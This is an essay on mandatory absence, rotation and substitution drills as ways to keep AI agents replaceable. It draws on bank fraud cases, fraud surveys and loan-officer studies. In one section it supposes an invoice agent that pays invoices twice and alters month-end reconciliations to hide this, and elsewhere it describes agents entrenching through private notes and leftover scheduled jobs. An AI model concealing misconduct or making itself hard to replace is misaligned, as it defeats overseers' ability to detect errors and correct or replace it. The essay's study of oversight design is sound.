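# Forced rotation, mandatory absence and substitution drills to keep AI agents replaceable

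## Why an organization might replace a working AI agent on purpose

Forced substitution means replacing whoever or whatever does a job because a rule or schedule requires it, even though there is no complaint about the work. Banks send employees away for two weeks at a stretch, and some software companies switch off machines while everything is running well. The practice has several forms. *Mandatory absence* is a rule that removes the incumbent (the person or AI agent now doing the job) from the work, and from access to it, for a fixed period. *Rotation* reassigns the job to a new holder after a set time. A *substitution drill* is a planned, temporary replacement to see what breaks, what comes to light and how long recovery takes. Each form needs a successor, meaning whoever or whatever takes over, temporarily or permanently.

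An AI agent can be an incumbent too. An agent is a language model together with the software, tools, permissions and stored memory that let it carry out tasks over many steps. For example, a mid-sized manufacturer might use one to handle supplier invoices. The language model reads each invoice and decides what to do with it. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, chooses what text the model receives and executes its commands. The agent's tools connect it to the purchasing database and the payment system, and its permissions let it approve payments up to a certain sum. Its memory is the notes, files, instructions and logs that it keeps between tasks. The firm can change any of these parts separately, but some are much harder to change than others.

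Agents of this kind are now common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. Respondents were describing their own employers, and "scaling" is a loose term. AI developers have gone further. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

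### How the invoice agent becomes hard to replace

After a year in the job, an invoice agent may have thousands of notes in its memory, such as that one supplier bills freight separately and another changed its part numbers in March. If the firm then installs a different language model but keeps the notes, the new model has to work from what the old one wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this kind of handover in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so that no model could know them from its training. They then compared a model's accuracy when it used notes compressed by another model with its accuracy when it used its own. Using the other model's notes changed accuracy by 9.91 percentage points for one model and 13.28 points for the other, with one improving and the other getting worse.

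Both models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to a current agent. The way the failure happens is more likely to carry over. The new system starts, the database returns results and no error message appears, but performance drops.

The agent's written instructions are also tailored to the old model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) is a case study of a commercial question-answering system whose developers must change models roughly every 12 months because suppliers retire the old ones. The paper reports that the coupling of prompt and model complicates the choice of a replacement, because a candidate that runs on a prompt written for its predecessor may look worse than it is.

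Meanwhile, the firm has adapted to the agent. The purchasing department sends exceptions in the layout the agent handles best, and the automatic checks look for the mistakes this model tends to make. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses the term "software production lock-in" for a similar dependence in software development, where a company fits its processes, knowledge bases, tools and tests to specific AI models. A company can have this problem even if it could immediately move its data and servers elsewhere.

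Some of the clerks who used to match invoices by hand have moved to other work, and the rest are out of practice. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who imitate their more successful peers and lose skill while they rely on AI. In the model, the threshold for adopting AI differs from the threshold for abandoning it. When everyone is still an expert, AI spreads only if workers do better with it than without it. Once the whole group relies on AI, it returns to unaided work only if workers who stop using AI relearn enough of the skill before they switch back to it. A temporary advantage of AI can lock everyone in if it lasts beyond a critical duration, which is shorter where skills erode faster. The model describes how lock-in can happen but can't predict when, because it has not yet been calibrated against data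 on real workers.

The few people who still understand the work may be the ones who run the agents, and they can leave. In *Optimizing Software Factories*, the investor Tunguz (2026) imagines three engineers in charge of twenty agents. In this scenario, if one engineer resigns, the organization loses a third of its knowledge of how to prompt, check and debug the agents.

### Replacement cost, hidden dependence and entrenchment

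*Replacement cost* is the total loss from putting a successor in the incumbent's place: the handover work plus the output lost until performance recovers. For an incumbent that has held the job for a time *t*,

R(t) = H(t) + L(t)

where *H* is the cost of the handover work and *L* adds up, day by day until recovery, the value of the successor's shortfall against the incumbent. *Entrenchment* is the rise of *R* with *t*. *Hidden dependence* is reliance on an incumbent that the organization does not know of until the incumbent is gone. A manager who knows that losing the invoice agent would cost six bad weeks has a dependence, and perhaps an expensive one, but it isn't hidden. Nor does a high replacement cost prove that the incumbent is good at the job. A better successor may still need the six weeks.

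Goyal and Ray measure parts of this in two ways. Their retained-performance ratio divides a successor's score with inherited memory by its score with memory it built itself, after subtracting from each the score that guessing would achieve. A ratio of 0.8 means that the successor keeps 80 percent of its above-guessing score when it uses inherited memory. Comparing the successor with itself separates the damage done by the handover from the successor's general ability. Their second measure, "Cost-to-Recover", is the least amount of resources a repair needs to bring the successor up to a target, such as 90 percent of its score with its own memory. If none of the repairs they tried reaches the target, the value is infinite. When the repair process had only the old model's notes to work from, it missed the 90 percent target in all 48 cases. When it also had the original records, it reached the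 target in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the swap. Most of the loss came from what the first model left out when it wrote the notes.

Cost-to-Recover belongs to *H*. It leaves out the invoices that go unpaid in the meantime, which a drill would have to count.

The firm's ordinary accounts don't show what replacing the agent would cost, because they record only what the firm has already spent on model fees, computing and salaries. If a clerk forgets how to settle a disputed invoice, the agent becomes harder to replace, but the payroll stays the same. Performance figures are little better as a guide, since they all come from days when the agent was working. A rise in accuracy could equally mean that invoices have become simpler or that the agent's private notes have become indispensable.

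The problem may shrink by itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides switching costs into work that AI can do and obstacles that it cannot easily remove. Cheap AI labor eliminates lock-in that comes only from the work of migration, such as mapping one data format onto another and testing the connections. It does not eliminate lock-in that comes from context nobody can export or counterparties who refuse to move. This seems right for the invoice agent's prompts and software connections, which another agent could probably rewrite quickly. But migration labor cannot recover facts that the old agent never wrote down. This part of the cost is the hardest to see, because the firm learns which facts are missing only when somebody needs one.

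### How economists explain the irreplaceable incumbent

Economists first studied this problem in suppliers and managers. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explains how a supplier chosen from many becomes hard to leave. Some investments have what he calls asset specificity, meaning they lose productive value if their owner redeploys them to another use or customer. Once buyer and supplier have made such investments, competition among many bidders gives way to exchange between a few, both during the contract and at renewal. Some specificity is obvious from the start, but some develops over time, and Williamson's example is the skill people acquire by doing the work. Similarly, the manufacturer may have had a dozen models to choose from in January, but by December only one has a year of notes and a department used to working with it.

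In a footnote, Williamson adds that specificity is partly a matter of design. A buyer can have the product redesigned to be less specific, at some sacrifice in performance. Agent memory offers the same trade. Besides free-form notes, Goyal and Ray tested a memory that stores facts in a fixed structure common to all models, and there a change of writer altered accuracy by only 0.0004. Such a memory can hold only the kinds of fact that its designers provided for. (It was also larger than the store of notes, and the models queried it differently, so the format alone may not explain the result.)

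Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, add a motive. They argue that managers spend the company's money on things that make them costly to replace. Suppose an investment of size *I* earns *a·B(I)*, where *a* is the manager's ability with that kind of asset and *B* grows with *I* at a falling rate. Each unit of investment costs *p*. The incumbent has ability *a₁*, and the best alternative manager has a lower ability *a₂*. The firm's value before the manager's pay is highest when the last unit invested earns just what it costs, *a₁B′(I) = p*. But the incumbent's pay depends on the difference between the firm's profits under the two managers, *(a₁ − a₂)B(I)*. That difference doesn't include *p*, because the money has already been spent by the time the board negotiates pay, whoever is in charge. The difference keeps growing after investment passes the level that is best for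 the firm, so a manager who owns little of the company invests beyond that level.

The argument also applies to employees well below top management. A secretary can keep records that nobody else can decode, and a plant manager can always be in the middle of a project that nobody else could finish. Shleifer and Vishny also describe promises that rest on a manager's personal reputation. Unlike a written contract, such a promise may not stay with the firm when the manager leaves. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an arrangement with a supplier that exists only in the agent's notes.

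None of this, including learning by doing, requires bad intent. Shleifer and Vishny grant that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the company, even though they also entrench the manager. When the invoice agent writes a useful note in a shorthand that suits its own model, it becomes more accurate but also harder to replace. A clerk who sensibly stops practicing a task that the agent does better also makes the agent harder to replace. Neither involves wrongdoing, so a search for misconduct would not detect them.

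Shleifer and Vishny assume that the board can tell roughly how much better the company does under the incumbent than it would under someone else, if only by looking at an industry benchmark. The firm with the AI agent is worse off in this respect, because no industry benchmark covers one manufacturer's undocumented exceptions. Where accurate evaluation is difficult, the two economists expect companies to fall back on simple rules that make entrenchment harder, such as a fixed cap on what each division may invest. Replacing the incumbent on a fixed schedule is a similarly blunt rule, though they don't propose it.

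### What forced substitution can be for

One reason to remove an incumbent agent is to expose misconduct that it can keep hidden only while it is present. Suppose the invoice agent has been paying some invoices twice and adjusting the reconciliation at the end of each month so that the totals agree. If the agent is away at month-end, the totals won't agree. The banks' two-week rule rests on this reasoning. For this purpose, the successor's speed hardly matters, but the incumbent's exclusion has to be complete. Any scheduled jobs it has left running must also stop, and the exclusion has to last past the next time the agent would need to hide the misconduct.

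To measure replacement cost, a firm has to switch to a successor it would really use, with an ordinary workload and about as much warning as a real loss would bring. Organizations also lose models for reasons other than age, as when the US Defense Department replaced Claude in 2026. A firm whose supplier retires a model every year learns this cost anyway, but by then it can't go back to the old model.

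The remaining purpose is to keep an alternative in working order, much as Netflix and Google plan outages to practice losing their own servers. For this purpose, the firm should help the successor as much as possible, announce the date, repeat the exercise often and fix whatever goes wrong.

A drill designed for one of these purposes can work badly for another, most clearly in how it handles the handover of memory. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had agents work through linked series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, and changed the language model partway while keeping the harness the same. When a small model took over from a larger one of the same family, it completed 28.6 percent of the remaining tasks with the larger model's full history and 14.7 percent with a summary. A firm that wants a working standby would therefore hand over the full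 history. But the successors also picked up their predecessors' habits. In the shopping tasks, the larger model normally mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the small one, but after inheriting the small model's history, it did so almost as rarely as the small model. Choi and colleagues caution that these shifts do not by themselves establish what caused the changes in performance, but they are still worrying for a firm looking for misconduct. If the old invoice agent approved everything from one supplier without question, a successor that reads the full history may well do the same, and the drill will miss the problem. A successor that starts from only the invoices is more likely to notice, but it will also be slower, so the firm will overestimate what a real changeover would cost with the notes intact.

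Advance warning and frequent practice also serve some purposes of a drill while undermining others. Announcing the date helps staff prepare, but it gives a dishonest incumbent time to hide evidence. A standby that took over last week will do well this week, as the firm wants, but the result can't be used to estimate what an unrehearsed successor would cost. A drill must also be long enough for its purpose. An hour's changeover every Friday might keep a second AI agent ready, but it would probably never include the month-end accounts. If the firm wants its own clerks to remain able to take over, an hour may be too short for them to relearn anything, and each drill has to come before they forget the work.

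## Banks that send employees away: the two-week absence rule

Bank supervisors in the United States and India expect banks to keep certain employees away from their work for about two weeks in a row each year. The rule covers traders, people who send wire transfers and others who can move money or change the books. It is meant to expose fraud, since an embezzler may have to keep hiding the missing money for years after taking it.

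### How an absence exposes a fraud

In *Vacations*, a briefing for Oklahoma bankers, Zavoina (2021) describes a long-serving employee of a New York bank whom prosecutors accused of stealing about $1.7 million over 12 years. The charges were still pending at the time. According to the complaint, she kept money that customers had sent in to pay off their loans. The bank's records still showed those loans as unpaid, so she moved the due dates back. When the later dates arrived, she invented new loans and used them to pay off the old ones.

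Then an illness forced her to take leave. In January 2021 the bank took money from a customer's deposit to cover a loan that looked overdue, and the customer objected that the loan had been paid off in 2019. Zavoina attributes the discovery to the employee's absence, because she was not there to hide what she had done.

In frauds of this type, the offender makes a false record that will hold up only until a payment falls due or somebody compares it with another record. Before then, the offender replaces it with a new false record. If the offender is away, the record isn't replaced in time, and the books no longer agree with the cash, the customer or another bank. Somebody else then has to deal with the discrepancy and can't reach the offender for an explanation.

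That last step matters because a trusted employee can often talk a discrepancy away. Zavoina describes a woman with more than 20 years at a bank who handled payments to car dealers. Large sums passed through her suspense accounts, which hold money until someone assigns it to the right account. When auditors asked her about these accounts, she had answers. During one of her rare vacations, the employee filling in asked the same kind of question, and the bank found well over $100,000 that nobody could account for.

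How long the absence must last depends on how often the fraud needs attention. Suppose an offender has to renew one false entry every 30 days, and the absence starts on a random day. A 14-day absence then has a 14 in 30 chance, or 47 percent, of including the renewal date. If there are five such entries, falling due at independent random points in the month, the chance of catching at least one is

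1 − (16/30)⁵ ≈ 96 percent.

For a seven-day absence, the figures are 23 percent for one entry and 74 percent for five, so a fraud that has grown to many entries is much easier to catch this way than a small one. But the calculation assumes that the offender can't prepare. An offender who knows when the leave begins may be able to renew every entry the day before and set the next due dates after the leave ends.

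### What the Federal Reserve asks of banks

The best-known version of the rule is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR 96-37, 1996). The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, said in the covering letter that it issued the guidance because of recent trading losses "caused by illegal activities." In October 2025 it removed references to reputational risk from the guidance but kept the absence rule.

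A bank first identifies its sensitive positions. It considers all employees but concentrates on those who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books and records, and on anyone who can influence or cause such activities. The Federal Reserve singles out trading and wire transfers, particularly staff in those areas who also reconcile accounts. Someone who does both jobs can make a false entry and then clear the discrepancy it causes.

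Employees in these positions should be absent for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence must also be long enough for all pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor the transactions that the employee normally starts or processes. If a trading desk's transactions take three weeks to settle, a two-week absence would end before someone independent had checked all of them.

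The bank must also cut off remote access to its systems, and colleagues may not carry out instructions from the absent employee. The Federal Reserve gives "primary importance" to having another employee process the absent person's daily work. If the work waits until the employee returns, no one else sees anything unusual in it, and the employee can deal with any discrepancies then.

A bank can meet the requirement with vacation, rotated assignments, or a combination of the two. Smaller banks might rotate assignments continuously instead of requiring leave. Managers may grant exceptions, but they should document them and tell the internal auditors who has one and why.

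Other American authorities ask for absences of different lengths. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has endorsed two uninterrupted weeks since 1995, but only as guidance. Oklahoma's administrative code requires five consecutive banking days. Zavoina thinks this is often long enough for something to go wrong with a fraud.

Zavoina was once the whole compliance department of a small bank and was exempt from the rule there, because someone who never handled cash, loans or ledger entries posed little risk of fraud and because a replacement would have been hard to find. This exemption is reasonable when the aim is to catch fraud. It is a mistake when the aim is to find out how much a bank depends on one person, since the bank would learn the most from the absence of someone it can't easily replace.

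Zavoina does see this other use of leave, since a few days without an employee may show that the written procedures are inadequate or that nobody else has had enough training to do the job. But in its guidance, the Federal Reserve doesn't ask banks to record how much slower the substitute was, which tasks went undone or how long recovery took. A bank could follow the guidance every year and still have no estimate of how much replacing the employee would disrupt its work.

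### India's unannounced leave

The Reserve Bank of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) requires banks to send employees in sensitive positions on leave for at least 10 consecutive working days every year, without advance notice. Each bank lists its sensitive positions under a board-approved policy and reviews the list periodically. During the leave, employees lose access to all physical and virtual work resources except internal or corporate email.

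Ten working days is usually two calendar weeks, about the same length as in the American guidance. The main difference is the lack of warning. An employee who learns of the leave on the morning it begins cannot renew false entries in advance. The New York employee's illness probably had a similar effect.

Some accounts connect the Indian rule with a fraud at Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned lender. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the rule was "apparently aimed at" such frauds. Two diamond dealers, acting with some of the bank's officials, cheated the bank of about 140 billion rupees through fraudulent letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that one bank gives another on a customer's behalf. A rule that removed the officials without notice would have been a sensible response, because they would have had no time to coordinate with each other or with the customer.

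However, there is only weak evidence that the fraud led the RBI to make the leave a surprise. The RBI's circular does not mention Punjab National Bank, and ThePrint also describes the leave in the previous circular, from April 2015, as "surprise" leave, so the surprise element may be older than the scandal. The change in length is clearer. The 2015 circular suggested "a few days (say 10 working days)", and the 2021 rule made 10 days the minimum.

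The exception for email is a weakness, because absent employees who can't enter a transaction themselves can still answer a substitute's questions or ask a colleague to leave something alone. Zavoina warns against this kind of message, in which the absent employee promises to sort out an imbalance after returning. The Federal Reserve's ban on carrying out an absent employee's instructions deals with only part of the problem, since a dishonest employee may need only to give the substitute an explanation that persuades them to wait.

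### John Rusnak traded through his vacations

John Rusnak was a currency trader at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. The federal indictment in *United States of America v. John M. Rusnak* (District of Maryland) puts the loss he concealed between 1997 and 2002 at $691,204,113. His method of concealment needed so much upkeep that a real two-week absence should have endangered it.

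Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) describes how Rusnak hid heavy losses from betting on the Japanese yen. He invented pairs of currency options, contracts that give their buyer the right to exchange currencies at a fixed price. In each pair, Allfirst supposedly sold one option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore for a large payment and bought another from the same bank for the same amount, so no cash had to move.

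The option that Allfirst had "sold" expired the same day and disappeared from the books. The one it had "bought" typically lasted about a month and appeared on the books as a valuable asset, which offset the real losses there. Rusnak had to replace it with another before it expired.

Rusnak also had to do more frequent work to keep the fraud hidden. Allfirst limited his trading by a daily estimate of how much he might lose, but the employee who checked this estimate used a spreadsheet that took figures from Rusnak's own computer. Rusnak lowered the estimate by reporting late-day trades that did not exist. Finance staff from Allied Irish Banks later sampled 58 days and found such trades on 52 of them. According to the indictment, he also entered false trades in the accounts he held with other banks for Allfirst, then changed or reversed them before the accounts were due to be settled each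 month.

Eugene Ludwig, the former bank regulator who led the inquiry, concluded that Allfirst let Rusnak keep trading from his computer while he was on vacation, which defeated the purpose of the two-week rule, according to Bushe in the Irish Echo. Rusnak also traded from home and at night without adequate monitoring. His personnel file would have shown that he took his leave, even though he kept working through it.

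If Allfirst had locked him out, the invented late-day trades would have stopped at once, and the estimate of his possible losses would probably have risen. Some of the invented options might also have expired without a replacement, leaving a gap in the books. But someone would still have had to notice these changes. Promontory Financial Group found that he sometimes left the same late-day figure in place for three days in a row and nobody noticed. A back-office employee had also stopped confirming his paired options with the Asian banks, apparently at his urging.

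The choice of substitute would also have mattered. Another currency trader, who sat next to Rusnak and might have seemed the natural substitute, worked under him from June 2001. A subordinate may hesitate to question the boss's trades, and may have come to see them as normal.

To shut out a trader like Rusnak completely, a bank has to cut off remote connections, automatic data feeds from the trader's own computer, and help from colleagues who would act for him. To shut out an AI agent, a firm would also have to suspend the agent's credentials.

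### Jérôme Kerviel and the leave he avoided

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made huge unauthorized bets on stock indexes that cost the bank €4.9 billion in January 2008. The bank's own inspectors wrote *Mission Green* (2008), so it may be less critical of the bank than an outside inquiry would be, but it describes in detail what managers overlooked.

Kerviel was reluctant to take vacation. The manager two levels above him raised the matter formally four times, in February and November 2007 and in Kerviel's annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007, but nothing changed. Kerviel repeatedly cited his father's death, and the manager accepted this explanation. The inspectors list the untaken vacation among the warning signs his superiors should have acted on, but give it less weight than his unusually high earnings or the large cash flows through his accounts.

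Some of the false trades that made his bets look hedged could have stayed on the books through a two-week absence without attracting attention. The inspectors counted 947 of these trades. He canceled them before anyone confirmed or settled them, then entered new ones. Many had start dates well in the future, and by market custom the bank sought confirmation of such trades only a few days before they began.

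The fraud would have been harder to hide without Kerviel's explanations. The inspectors found 39 warnings from control staff that were directly linked to the fraud. Staff usually followed procedures but did not check whether what Kerviel told them was true. He supported his answers with forged emails seven times. If he had been away and out of contact, control staff would have had to ask someone else.

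That person might have been his trading assistant, who had entered almost 15 percent of the false trades. The inspectors saw signs that the assistant was colluding with Kerviel, but they left the question to the courts. If the two were working together, sending only Kerviel away would have achieved little. The bank would have needed to replace both at once or give the work to someone from another team.

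The fraud came to light through a calculation of the bank's capital, not through an absence. At the end of 2007 Kerviel had eight false trades on the books, supposedly with another company in the Société Générale group. In early January he changed the other party to an outside firm. The bank's risk staff calculate how much the bank could lose if such a firm failed to pay, and on January 7 this figure jumped. They had a colleague question Kerviel, and she later admitted that she had not understood his explanation. He canceled the trades on January 9, the warning disappeared from the daily report, and the risk staff closed the matter.

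But on January 8, a day before Kerviel canceled the eight trades, a copy of the trading data that still included them had gone to the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank needed. On January 15 the accountants got a result far higher than they expected and began asking questions. Kerviel named a different firm as the other party and produced a forged document to prove it. Over the weekend of January 19, the bank contacted that firm and learned that the trades were fictitious. On January 20 it discovered that he had bet €49 billion on rising stock indexes.

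The accountants' copy worked much like a mandatory absence, because Kerviel could still change the live records but not the copy. This suggests that banks could supplement mandatory absences with a cheaper check, in which someone else reconciles copies of the books taken at unannounced times. This check would catch altered records but would not show whether anyone else could do the job.

Replacing people carelessly can also make oversight worse. Kerviel's immediate manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the post empty until April. During this gap, Kerviel himself approved one month's earnings for his main trading account, and by late March he had secretly built a position of about €5.5 billion.

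Afterward, the inspectors searched the bank's other trading desks for similar frauds. Their warning signs included few absences, unusual profit growth and inquiries from stock exchanges. They examined 315 employees and found nobody else using Kerviel's methods. Someone who rarely takes vacation is far more likely to be busy, anxious or fond of the work than to be hiding something. If a bank requires everyone in a sensitive position to take time away, it doesn't have to guess who is hiding something.

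### What the fraud statistics can and cannot show

Individual cases can't show how well absence rules work in general, so banks and auditors often turn to surveys such as *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The survey covers 2,402 cases of employees, managers and owners defrauding their own organizations, all investigated by ACFE examiners between January 2024 and September 2025. In 27 percent of cases, the victim organization had a policy of job rotation or mandatory vacation.

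| | Policy in place | No policy |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 12 months |

The median loss was 49 percent lower where the policy existed, and detection took a third less time. We would expect both differences if the rule worked, but the figures cover only frauds that had been discovered, and this alone could produce a gap.

In an invented example, a group of companies without an absence rule discovers three frauds, of $50,000, $128,000 and $300,000, so the median loss is $128,000. With the rule, they discover the same three and two smaller ones, of $20,000 and $65,000. The median falls to $65,000, although the thieves stole the same amounts in both cases. The rule helped by exposing two more frauds, but it did not halve the losses.

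The survey can also understate the rule's benefit, because examiners have no case to report when the rule deters an employee from stealing.

Organizations with an absence rule also tend to differ from those without one. All 18 of the controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower median losses, including a written code of conduct, for which the difference was 50 percent. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself. More likely, organizations that have one also have auditors, hotlines and attentive managers, and the same is probably true of those that require leave.

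Organization size is a less convincing explanation. Among organizations with at least 100 employees, 32 percent had a rotation or vacation policy, compared with 8 percent of smaller ones. But median losses varied only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the size groups, too little to explain a gap of $63,000. The type of business may matter more for how long fraud goes undetected. In banking and financial services, the median fraud lasted 8 months, the same as in organizations with the policy.

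The survey also puts rotation and mandatory vacation in one category, so its results don't distinguish a permanent change of job from two weeks away. It records whether a policy existed, which is weak evidence that anyone enforced it. Allfirst, for example, could have reported a policy even while Rusnak was trading on his vacations.

ACFE also lists refusal to take vacations as a warning sign. The median loss was $250,000 in cases where it appeared, compared with $104,000 overall. People with larger frauds to hide may be more afraid to leave. The difference could also reflect seniority, since owners and executives cause much larger losses than ordinary employees and may find it easier to refuse leave.

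To measure the effect of the rule itself, a researcher would need to compare similar employees or banks whose absences began at different times for reasons unrelated to suspected fraud. An Indian bank could do this with little extra effort, because it already has to send people away without notice. It could choose the dates at random and compare the irregularities found in positions where the incumbent was away with those found in similar positions where the incumbent was still at work. It could also record how far output fell under each substitute, which would measure part of the loss from replacing the incumbent. Economists have made roughly this kind of comparison using loan officers, whom some banks move to new posts on a fixed schedule.

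## Loan officers replaced by rule, illness or dismissal: three studies

A loan officer judges whether customers can repay a loan and keeps in touch with them until they do. Banks record every loan and every missed payment, so economists can follow an officer's customers before and after a new officer takes over. They have studied officers in Argentina and India who knew that a rule would soon move them, and customers in Chile whose officer fell ill, had a baby, resigned or lost the job.

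The results depend a good deal on what kind of knowledge the officer has. *Hard information* is information that one person can write down and another can check, such as a balance sheet or a missed payment. *Soft information* rests on the officer's judgment or on knowing the borrower. An officer may believe that a shopkeeper is honest, or that a farmer's brothers would help out after a bad harvest, but nobody at head office can check this.

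### Argentina: more accurate ratings before a handover

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studies a multinational bank's loans to 1,248 small and medium businesses in Argentina, handled by 100 loan officers. Each firm had one officer, who recommended how much to lend and gave the firm a risk rating every month. Ratings ran from 1 (safest) to 5, but officers could choose only 1, 2 or 3 because the bank reserved 4 and 5 for firms already in default or foreclosure.

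The bank recommended that an officer keep a firm for no more than three years, but managers applied this policy loosely. Of the pairings of officer and firm that reached 34 months, 58 percent ended within the next three months.

Comparing ratings before and after every change of officer would be misleading, because the bank often passed a firm in default to a specialist, and in those cases the firm's trouble caused the change. The three-year rule avoids this problem because the deadline depends on when the officer took on the firm, not on how the firm is doing. Each officer also took on firms at different times, so an officer might be about to hand over one firm while still getting to know another.

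A firm's prospects can change over three years regardless of which loan officer monitors it. To account for this, Hertzberg and colleagues compared each rating with the ratings other banks gave the same firm in the same month. Argentina's central bank collects these ratings, and the median firm in the sample dealt with seven banks.

They then tested how well the officers' ratings predicted default over the next 12 months. If the ratings are informative, firms rated 2 should default more often than firms rated 1. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, the gap was as follows:

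| When the officer gave the rating | Extra default risk of a firm rated 2 over a firm rated 1 |
|---|---|
| End of the first year | 20 percentage points |
| End of the second year | 0 |
| End of the third year, with rotation near | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, the bank learned nothing from the difference between a rating of 1 and a rating of 2 that it couldn't have learned from its competitors' ratings. A year later, the difference was very informative. The officers' errors were mostly too favorable to firms. Their ratings grew more favorable than other banks' during the first two years, and in the third year they downgraded firms until most of this optimism was gone.

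The same thing happened with firms whose officer ended up staying past the three years, so the officers were responding to the prospect of a successor. Growing familiarity with the firm is a poor explanation, because it is unlikely to have made the ratings worse in the second year.

The bank had a second rating for each firm, which a computer calculated from financial statements, repayment history and collateral. Officers had no discretion over it, so Hertzberg and colleagues used it as a placebo test. The accuracy of the computer's ratings showed no pattern around the deadline, though it too should have improved if firms had simply become easier to judge in their third year. This also suggests that officers collected the checkable facts at a similar rate throughout, and that their second-year ratings left out bad news they already had.

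The better ratings affected lending. Hertzberg and colleagues estimate that the bank's loans to these firms grew by 41 percent relative to other banks' loans between five and two quarters before the expected handover. Once officers were willing to identify the weak firms, the bank could lend more to the rest.

These figures are from the April 2008 draft. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2010, and the final estimates may differ somewhat.

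### Why an officer hides bad news, and why a successor changes that

An officer in this bank both arranged loans and reported on them, so a downgrade in the second year reflected badly on the officer's own earlier decisions. Hertzberg and colleagues model this by assuming that officers care only about how able the bank thinks they are. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

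Suppose half of all officers are good and half are poor. A good officer's loans turn out well 80 percent of the time and a poor officer's only 20 percent. When a firm gets into trouble, a good officer notices 75 percent of the time and a poor one 25 percent. If an officer reports trouble, the bank learns that the loan has gone wrong, which counts against the officer, and that the officer noticed, which counts in the officer's favor. The bank's estimate of the chance that this is a good officer becomes

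(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 43 percent.

The estimate started at 50 percent, so honesty has left the officer worse off. If nobody else will examine the firm, silence keeps the estimate at about 50 percent, so the officer stays quiet.

Now suppose a successor is about to take over. The successor didn't arrange the loan and has no reason to protect it. Since the successor is as likely to be good as poor, there is an even chance that he or she will notice the trouble and report it. The bank would then conclude that the first officer both made a bad loan and missed the warning signs, and its estimate would fall to

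(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 8 percent.

If the successor misses the trouble too, the estimate rises to about 62 percent. Staying silent now leads to an estimate of either 8 or 62 percent, which averages 35, so the officer does better by admitting the trouble and getting 43.

The threat doesn't always work, because people get little credit for reporting their own problems when spotting them is mostly luck. If a good officer noticed trouble only 60 percent of the time and a poor one 40 percent, reporting it would leave the estimate at 27 percent, while staying silent would leave it at 40 percent on average.

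In the full model, a struggling firm can also recover on its own, so an officer who waits early on may never have to report anything. The firm has less time to recover as the handover approaches, which fits the timing of the downgrades in the third year.

The officers' later careers support this account. Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on pay, so they judged careers by the number and value of the loans that the bank entrusted to each officer. Officers who downgraded a firm in the six months before an expected handover went on to manage fewer firms. If a successor made the downgrade instead, the earlier officer's loss was about 2.3 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the measure and the controls used. Officers who downgraded a firm in their own first six months suffered no detectable harm.

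Most officers seem to have understood this. Their firms received about ten times as many downgrades in the six months before an expected handover as in the six months after it. But the oldest quarter of officers did not change their ratings as rotation approached, presumably because their reputations were settled and they had less to lose.

A firm that copies only the rotation rule may not get the benefit. The Argentine bank knew which officer had given each rating, and an officer's portfolio shrank when a successor found something the officer should have reported. A manufacturer that lets one AI agent approve invoices and also write the monthly report on problem invoices gives that agent the same two roles the loan officers had. To benefit from rotation, it would have to keep those reports and compare them with what the successor finds. The comparison would be useful even if the threat of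 being found out did not change the agent's behavior.

Because the prospect of replacement was enough to make officers more honest, Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could rotate them at random, with fewer handovers. Under the fixed rule, ratings were most accurate around the third anniversary and misleading in the second year. An officer who might lose any firm in any month would always have a reason to be honest. This is a prediction, since the researchers observed only the three-year rule and can't say what a different interval, or no rule, would have done.

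### India: worse loans before a handover

A very similar rule worked much less well in India. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied crop loans from 14 rural branches of a partly government-owned bank between 2005 and 2012. Each branch's manager was its only loan officer, and the bank moved managers after about three years. The borrowers were small farmers who filed no tax returns, kept few records and had no public credit history. An officer knew how they had repaid earlier loans, but learned most other things about them by meeting them.

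Every loan ran for one year, and the farmer repaid it all at once. An officer with less than a year left in the branch could therefore expect any new loan to fall due after another officer had taken over.

| When the officer made the loan | Increase in default rate over earlier loans |
|---|---|
| Last six months of the expected term | 10 percentage points |
| Last three months | 18 percentage points |
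| Last month | 22 percentage points |

Default here means missing the due date. Farmers defaulted on 63 percent of all loans, partly because politicians often stepped in to protect them from the bank. A rise of 10 points is thus a relative increase of about 16 percent, and a rise of 22 points is one of about 35 percent. The bank classed only 27 percent of loans as non-performing, generally after they had been overdue for about a year.

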